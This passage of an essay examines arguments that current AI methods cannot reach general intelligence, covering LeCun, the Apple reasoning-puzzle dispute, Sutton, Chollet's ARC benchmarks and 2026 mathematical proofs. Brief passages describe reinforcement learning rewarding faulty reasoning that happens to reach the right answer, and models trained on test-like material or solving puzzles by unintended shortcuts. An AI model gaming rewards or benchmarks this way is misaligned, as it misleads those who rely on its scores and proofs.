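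The most important false assumption is therefore that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* states that a model cannot roll back an early error. The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can then write that the step was wrong, redo it and still reach the right answer. Other software can also help it find errors. A programming system runs its code, gets an error message and rewrites the faulty part, and in the very long machine-checked proofs of 2026 a checker rejected every invalid step. A model can only repair errors that it or another program notices. There is no such checker for a business plan, and nobody has shown that a model catches 99 per cent of its mistakes in one. LeCun's argument still holds for a system that writes a long answer in one pass with nothing to test it against.

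### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

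The team ran 25 trials per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

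*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied within days, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point was that Apple had marked models as failing on a puzzle with no solution, which involved ferrying six or more pairs of people across a river in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short, sometimes writing that they would stop to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right. Lawsen admitted to having run too few trials for firm statistics, and an earlier version of the reply had misjudged how much text the task required.

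Apple's team then dropped the impossible river puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi cases above 12 disks. They defended the rest, and their case was stronger than their critics'. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model could have reached its token limit. Models also failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. If a model made errors at a constant rate, its first mistake should come at about the same move however many disks there were, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

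An independent replication partly supported each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. However, the model solved river-crossing puzzles that had a solution even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were small ones with few possible solutions, such as five pairs and a boat for three.

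Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small inaccuracies build up in the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, and that the output goes wrong once they cross a threshold. Accuracy should then stay close to 100 per cent up to a certain length and fall away after it, so an apparently sudden collapse need not be a collapse of reasoning. They tested this on eight repetitive tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. Their formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case, and a formula that assumed independent errors did not fit.

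Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small, cheap model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a new call to the model for each move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a model errs once in 1,000 calls and its errors are independent, a wrong answer wins such a vote about once in a billion times, so the risk of failure over a million moves is about 0.1 per cent. The actual run made no mistakes, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

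Apple's team could fairly answer that people had supplied the strategy and an ordinary program had divided up the work. The puzzle also splits into tiny steps, which most real projects don't. Still, engineers have known since the early days of computing that a very reliable system can contain unreliable components. Apple's results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were poor at following long procedures by themselves. They were always weak evidence of a permanent limit, because they came from a few models at one moment.

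### What a child sees

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information to learn about the world from. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A large language model had learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child had taken in about 50 times as much data.

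He has since revised the figures, and the fifty-fold gap has disappeared. The September 2025 slides give the child 1.1 × 10^14 bytes and the language model 0.9 × 10^14. In July 2026 he put both at roughly 10^14, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). Over 16,000 waking hours, the child's new figure works out at about 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier estimate. His estimate of the amount of text has more than quadrupled.

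Raw bytes are a poor measure because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. If one counts words instead, models receive far more data than children do. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while developers had by then trained models on trillions of tokens. This supports LeCun in a different way, because children plainly learn language from far less of it. But an inefficient method can still succeed if it has enough data.

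The argument is still right that text leaves out some knowledge of the physical world. Few people write down what happens to the water when a bottle falls over, because everyone has seen it. A model trained only on text will have gaps there, which fits the contrast between clumsy robots and fluent chatbots. It is much less clear that these gaps matter for law or mathematics. People who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data LeCun counts and reason as well as anyone, though they do have touch and hearing. Developers have also trained most leading models on images, but LeCun objects that turning images into tokens loses most of the information about how the physical world works.

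### Planning with a model of the world

LeCun's third argument, about planning, is that a text predictor only continues a string of symbols and has nothing like a world model. A world model, in his sense, predicts what state the world will be in after a given action, so a system that has one can compare possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. His example is a trip from New York University to Paris. The traveller first decides to fly, then how to get to the airport, and only later how to get past the people on the pavement, using a more detailed model at each stage.

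Taken literally, the argument is too strong. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network's next moves fitted the altered board. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the network contained a representation of "rabbit", a word to end it with. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So predicting one token at a time doesn't rule out preparing for a later one.

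But these inner models can be shallow. In 2025 Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its answers implied a law of force that was nothing like Newton's and that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that predicted orbits well without learning the underlying physics. This was a small model trained on one task, so the result doesn't show what much larger models contain, but it is the best evidence here for LeCun's side.

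LeCun's alternative starts from the difficulty of predicting video. A network can give a probability to every possible next token of text, but not to every possible next picture, and if it has to predict each pixel, it tends to produce a blurred average of the possible outcomes. In LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers. Another part of the network uses the numbers for the piece it has to predict the numbers, rather than the pixels, for a missing or future piece. Training reduces the gap between the predicted numbers and the actual ones, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the path of each droplet from a falling bottle. The network could make prediction trivially easy by giving every scene the same numbers, so the designers add a term to the training that forces the numbers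 to vary.

PPC Land reports that in early results from Meta, where LeCun worked until late 2025, the prediction error of the V-JEPA video models jumps when an object in a film breaks the laws of physics. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes another Meta model, from December 2025, that handles images and text with 1.6 billion parameters. It matched the best slightly larger conventional models on visual understanding, with just over a third as many decoding operations. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, then raised $1.03 billion before it had a product.

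In May 2026 LeCun and two colleagues published a theorem on when a version of JEPA learns the true causes behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires those causes to follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data to cover the possibilities evenly. The researchers tested it on images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm. When the arm's positions covered the whole range evenly, the network recovered the joint angles almost perfectly, scoring about 0.95 out of 1. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the score never rose above 0.5. This is awkward for a theory inspired by children and animals, which spend much of their time pursuing goals. Within days, the group published a second paper, which found current world models brittle.

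In September 2026 an AMI Labs vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). JEPA may well be a better way to control robots and factories. Nothing LeCun's group has shown comes close to the range of a language model, so his case still rests on what he thinks language models can't do.

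### Learning from experience

Sutton's objection would apply even to a language model that made no mistakes. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which is different from learning what will happen if one does something. In ordinary conversation, the model gets no signal about whether it said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward, so a system can test what it knows against what happens. A language model can answer a question about what will probably happen next, but it does not change if something else happens.

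Sutton ties this to what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any developer to teach a system in advance everything it will need. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how the office works, and no training data could have contained that. He thinks that all animals learn this way, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

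"Mimicking people" is an outdated description of modern training. Patel pointed out that developers now reward models for solving mathematical problems, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He agreed that a system looking for a proof does in some sense have a goal. That concession also applies to programming, where a program either runs or crashes, and to any other work whose results a computer can check.

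Patel also asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that in principle it could, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become stuck in it, and then lost to people using methods that scale better. This is a generalisation about researchers' habits, not evidence of a limit on the technology. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build systems that work much as Sutton wants.

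Sutton's argument about what happens after training is stronger. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but a network that learns something new often overwrites what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In June 2025 a team at MIT tested a partial solution. Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and then trained on them, and the team used reinforcement learning to reward the notes that helped most. The model answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages correctly without being able to look back at them, compared with about 33 per cent when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it took in one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones fell.

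Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Sutton and colleagues gave an image-recognition network thousands of small tasks, one after another, and its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent at the start to 77 per cent by the 2,000th. The network kept its ability to learn when they used continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few of the least-used units. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that method. But the 2024 experiments mostly tested whether networks could learn new things, not whether they remembered old ones, and nobody has yet shown that the cure works at the scale of a large language model.

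For now, Sutton's argument holds for the systems people use. The notes these systems keep may be enough for a task that lasts a day, but they are a poorer substitute for years of experience in a job, where much of what a person learns is never written down.

### What this means for "no path"

LeCun's arguments describe a bare text predictor that writes its answer once and never checks it. Few people in 2026 are trying to reach general intelligence with such a system. Developers have added reinforcement learning, images, software tools and written step-by-step reasoning to text predictors. If they also found a way for these systems to learn safely from their daily work, Sutton's main objection would no longer apply, and people would probably still call them language models.

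The alternatives that LeCun and Sutton propose don't support Calo's argument much either. LeCun's JEPA is a neural network that learns from data by small corrections, and he wants to plan with it by searching through possible actions. Sutton proposes reinforcement learning, one of the fields in which Calo saw no path to general intelligence. If either man is right about what will work, the methods of 2017 did lead towards general intelligence, and most of the industry has been extending the wrong one. That could delay general intelligence by years, since a company that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on language models won't switch methods quickly, but reaching it would not require a kind of method nobody has yet thought of.

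## François Chollet's ARC tests of learning something new

Sutton's main complaint was that a language model doesn't learn from what happens to it. François Chollet, a French engineer who created the popular deep learning library Keras and later worked at Google, has been trying since 2019 to measure the related ability to learn new skills efficiently. His tests bear directly on Calo's claim, which would have been supported if scores had plateaued near zero while developers spent more and more.

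### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, because a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can give a program any level of skill at a task. A student who has memorised every past exam paper may get full marks without being able to handle a new kind of question. Similarly, a program could beat the world chess champion and have almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

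Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two beginners reach the same standard at the piano, one after a year and the other after ten, the first has learned more efficiently.

The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For each task, Chollet compares three quantities with the length of the shortest adequate solution:

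- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has the best program for the training examples alone.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning.

A task then adds to the system's intelligence roughly as follows, and the total is an average over all the tasks in the chosen range:

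value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and master a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. Nobody can calculate real scores this way, because no general method for finding the shortest program can exist. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should choose tasks where the examples don't give away the answer and everyone starts with similar knowledge. The formula leaves out the cost of computing, which later became a large part of the argument.

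*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. This matters for forecasts because a machine that could do most people's jobs would change the world even if it had learned inefficiently. Skill without efficient learning might therefore be enough for many of the effects that people hope for or fear.

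### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle has two to six example pairs of grids, of up to 30 by 30 squares in up to ten colours. A hidden rule turns each input grid into its output. The invented puzzle below is much smaller than a real one but works the same way. Dots are black squares, and R, B, G and Y are red, blue, green and yellow.

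```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input     R R . .      . . G .      R . . .      . Y Y Y
          R . . .      . . . .      . . G G      . . . .
          . . . B      B B . .      . . G G      R R . .
          . . . .      . . . .      . . . .      . . . .

Output    . . . .      . . . .      . . . .         ?
          . . . .      . . . .      . . . .
          R R . .      . . . .      . . G G
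          R . . .      B B . .      . . G G
```

The rule that fits all three pairs is that the largest shape falls to the bottom and the others vanish. The first pair would also fit a rule that red shapes fall and everything else vanishes, but in the second pair a blue shape falls. Both of those pairs would fit a rule that the leftmost shape falls, but in the third pair the red square on the left disappears. Applying the largest-shape rule to the test gives three yellow squares in the bottom row and nothing else, although no example contained any yellow. A solver must get every square right and usually has two attempts.

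Memorising answers shouldn't help, because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle and the organisers keep the official test puzzles hidden. Solving them also requires only what young children already know, such as how to count and that objects persist, which Chollet calls core knowledge. A model trained on most of the internet should therefore have little advantage.

This protection is incomplete, because a developer who can't see the hidden puzzles can still write thousands of similar ones and train a model on those. In late 2025 ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit organisation that now runs the tests, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include it. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material.

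### The first version and o3

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for nearly five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, answering directly, solved none. By June 2024, when Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, the record was about a third. Crowd workers averaged 77 per cent, and graduates in science and engineering solved nearly all the puzzles.

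Language models had meanwhile become thousands of times larger, and Chollet concluded that they were a dead end for AGI. He said so on the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, adding that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money and attention towards language models. Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark approvingly in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* in 2026.

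On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. It scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. For the higher score it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles. The cheaper o3 that it released in April 2025 scored only 53 per cent at the medium setting. But costs fell quickly, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5 per cent for $11.64 a puzzle.

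### The second version

The low scores on the first version concealed that about half the test was open to crude search. When ARC Prize pooled all the entries from 2020, it found that 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one of them. ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, left out puzzles of that kind and combined several rules in one puzzle. The organisers tried the new puzzles on more than 400 members of the public. At least two people solved each puzzle, but the average person solved only about 60 per cent, so the often-quoted human score of 100 per cent is the group's combined result.

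Reasoning models at first scored a few per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which had to run offline on limited hardware, reached 24 per cent for about $0.20 a puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 54 per cent for a system from the company Poetiq, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored between 69 and 75 per cent, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90 per cent on both versions by July 2026. In the 2026 competition four teams passed 85 per cent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent using open-source AI without internet access.

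### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. There are 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are for the competition.

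*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' technical paper, explains the scoring. For each level the AI completes, the organisers divide the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI took, and square the result. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that took 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

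Gemini 3.1 Pro led at the launch with 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The squared penalty explains only a little of this low score. The organisers planned to stop a run at about five times the human count, when a completed level would still earn 4 per cent, so a model scoring below 1 per cent must have completed very few levels beyond the easiest.

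GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8 per cent in July and Claude Opus 5 to 30.2 per cent later that month. On 3 September Greg Kamradt reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the new model had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent in a second set-up. It had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The second run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game.

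| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early AI scores | 20% | A few per cent | Below 1% |
| Time until an AI system scored about 90% | 5 years | At most 16 months | 5 months, in the second set-up |
| Best by December 2026 | Over 90% | Over 90% | 81.2% standard, 100% in the second set-up |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures for the third version. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record in the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in the second set-up but only 70.3 per cent in the standard one.

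The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records. The difference first attracted attention in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. It scored 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test.

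The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the test, which seems the right place to draw the line. Human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter gives the better comparison with people, while the standard set-up is better for comparing companies. Astra's 99.9 per cent should therefore not be compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as it was in many news stories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than in the standard test at maximum effort.

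### Learning, search or both

Most of the successful systems search for a rule by generating candidates and testing them, but they use learned knowledge to decide which to try. The 2020 winner was close to pure search. A more recent search program, described in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network and solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 31.5 per cent in the competition, more than either did alone.

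Many competition entries also literally learn while they take the test. In test-time training, the program makes extra examples by rotating the puzzle's grids and swapping their colours, then uses them to adjust a neural network before answering. The network is therefore slightly different for each puzzle.

Poetiq's system used what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. A language model generates a rule, often as a short program, and ordinary software runs it on the examples. If the rule were "the shape furthest to the left falls", it would fail on the third example, and the model would generate another. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

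Astra does much of this without special software. According to Kamradt's report, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game's state and plan its moves. By the organisers' measure, Astra learns within a game faster than most people do. But the model itself does not change, so ARC hardly tests the kind of learning that Brooks and Sutton find missing, which builds up over months.

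### Dead end or hidden gap

On one reading of this history, Chollet was wrong about language models. He called them a dead end in June 2024, and within six months a language model had beaten his test. Models from the same line then beat two harder versions he designed to expose their weaknesses, each more quickly than the last.

Chollet can reply that he was criticising models that simply predict the next token, and he has good evidence against those. GPT-4.5, one of the largest, scored about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, while much smaller models that reasoned at length did far better. In October 2024, two months before the o3 result, he had recommended combining deep learning with a search for programs, and he thought o3 did something similar. But this defence doesn't help Calo, because the advance came from a better combination of machine learning, reinforcement learning and search,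 the three techniques on Calo's list.

The other reading is that each version revealed a real weakness that high scores elsewhere had hidden. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but in the official test it still could not work out games that most people learn in minutes. Anyone who judged it by its mathematics alone would have expected too much, which is the mistake Brooks warned about when he distinguished performance from competence.

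Researchers disagree about what that weakness was. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game, using software that people had written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize concluded that the model could see the games well enough but could not adapt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend mainly on perception, since the models have to read a picture as rows of numbers. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because software made for one game can also help a model read that game's screen. The gains from preserving the model's reasoning suggest that the test caused some of the gap by making the model forget.

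Both readings can be right, but they lead to different forecasts. The gaps were real, but they were poor evidence of a limit, because developers closed them within months by extending existing methods. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in its scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months.

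### What a solved test shows

A high score means very different things for different systems. Researchers at Cognizant trained a model only on ARC material. It had 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After about four hours of training on one graphics processor, it solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, roughly matching o3's score in its cheaper run. It managed only 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and can't do anything else. Its skill came from task-specific training, which Chollet described in 2019 and designed ARC to prevent.

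*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built so tightly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. A solver can also produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state their rules for simple ARC-style puzzles, and found that o3 reached correct answers by unintended shortcuts much more often than people did. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the same doubt about today's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 and proposes testing whether a model can reuse a rule in closely related tasks.

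The case for generality is stronger with Astra, because the same model also writes software and does research calculations in physics. Nobody could have prepared it for the particular hidden games, though ARC Prize had previewed the format in summer 2025, about a year before the result, and OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games. The games are also small, with exact rules, a clear end to each level and no other people, whereas a new employee has to work out what a manager wants even when the manager is unsure. So the result removes one reason to think AI systems can't handle novelty, but it doesn't show that they can handle it in an office.

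### Chollet's own timeline

Chollet has shortened his AGI forecast as ARC scores have risen. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI in about five years, around 2030, instead of the ten years he had previously predicted, because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen. At the end of that year, ARC Prize still thought AGI would require new ideas.

After Astra's result, Chollet looked through the model's reasoning and described its behaviour as genuinely new, but he declined to call it AGI because only benchmark scores were available so far. Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, reported both remarks. Chollet's organisation defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

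When o3's score came out, he also wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Ordinary people may not find that easy. If they don't, the new test could reveal an important weakness in AI, but it wouldn't show whether Chollet's criterion for AGI had been met.

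## The mathematical results of 2026

Unlike ARC puzzles, which most people find easy and whose writers know the answers, open problems in mathematics are hard for everyone. Nobody knows their answers, so no developer can have put them in the training data. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, still rated the models of the time at about the level of contest problems. Ten months later, a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The systems behind results like this combine all three techniques on Calo's list, so they test his claim directly.

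### How the systems find proofs

A model is first trained to predict the next token in text such as textbooks, research papers and computer code, and from this it learns a huge number of definitions, theorems and typical arguments. It also learns to imitate bad arguments, and at this stage it often writes proofs that read well but are wrong.

Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write arguments that work. Suppose it writes 16 solutions to a problem whose answer is 42, and four of them end in 42. A program gives those four a reward of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. The method DeepSeek used to train its R1 model subtracts this average from each reward, which gives +0.75 for the correct solutions and −0.25 for the wrong ones, before rescaling. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions slightly more likely and those of the wrong ones slightly less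 likely. Over many problems, the model acquires habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying a small case first or rechecking a doubtful step.

Nobody has to mark the solutions by hand, so developers can do this on an enormous scale. But the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, so developers have to keep finding problems that it solves only some of the time. Faulty reasoning that happens to end in 42 also earns the full reward, which is a serious weakness when the goal is a proof.

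Search happens while the model is working on a new problem. A reasoning model tries and abandons approaches in its written working, and developers can run many copies at once. If one attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a proof, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Roughly 297 of the attempts will fail, and many of those will look like proofs, so the extra attempts are useful only to someone who can identify a correct one.

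A proof checker can do that. The most popular is Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to test every step. This is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
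  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* is twice some number *k*, and *b* is twice some number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *n*. The other lines are the proof, which gives *k* + *m* as *n* and uses a standard procedure called omega for the arithmetic. If a model wrote *k* × *m* instead, Lean would reject the line with an error message, and the model could try again.

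This is the clearest example of error correction, which LeCun's argument about compounding errors leaves out. A proof checker also lets developers split a long proof into thousands of small theorems that copies of a model can work on in parallel. A team of Claude agents used this approach to translate Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The agents proved more than 30,000 intermediate theorems and used about 29,500 of them.

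The checker is not always part of the search, though. In August 2026 an early version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens and translated the arguments into Lean only afterwards, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

AlphaGo Zero already combined much of this in 2017, using the rules of Go to determine whether an attempt had succeeded. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, applied the same design to mathematics, using Lean to check proofs. Researchers in 2017 lacked a network that could propose sensible steps in a proof. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but a proof can continue in unlimited ways. Pretraining on text later gave networks the knowledge they needed to propose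 sensible steps.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates that number with an error of only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error stays small however far one counts, growing not much faster than the square root of the number reached. For primes below a trillion, this limits the error to about 1.1 million.

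Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. The points where the function equals zero are called its zeros, and all the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip. Under the hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line. A zero off that line would make the distribution of the primes less regular.

AI systems approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that a band of fixed width along the edge of the strip contains no zeros. Mathematicians had previously proved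 this only for a band that narrows higher up the strip. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

Levent Alpöge, who produced that proof with Claude, is a mathematician at Anthropic with a doctorate from Princeton. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told an interviewer his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He started the proof from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics.

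Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated ten times, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)^10, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial. To use the same argument on the primes, Alpöge needed something like a way to differentiate whole numbers, and ordinary calculus has no such operation.

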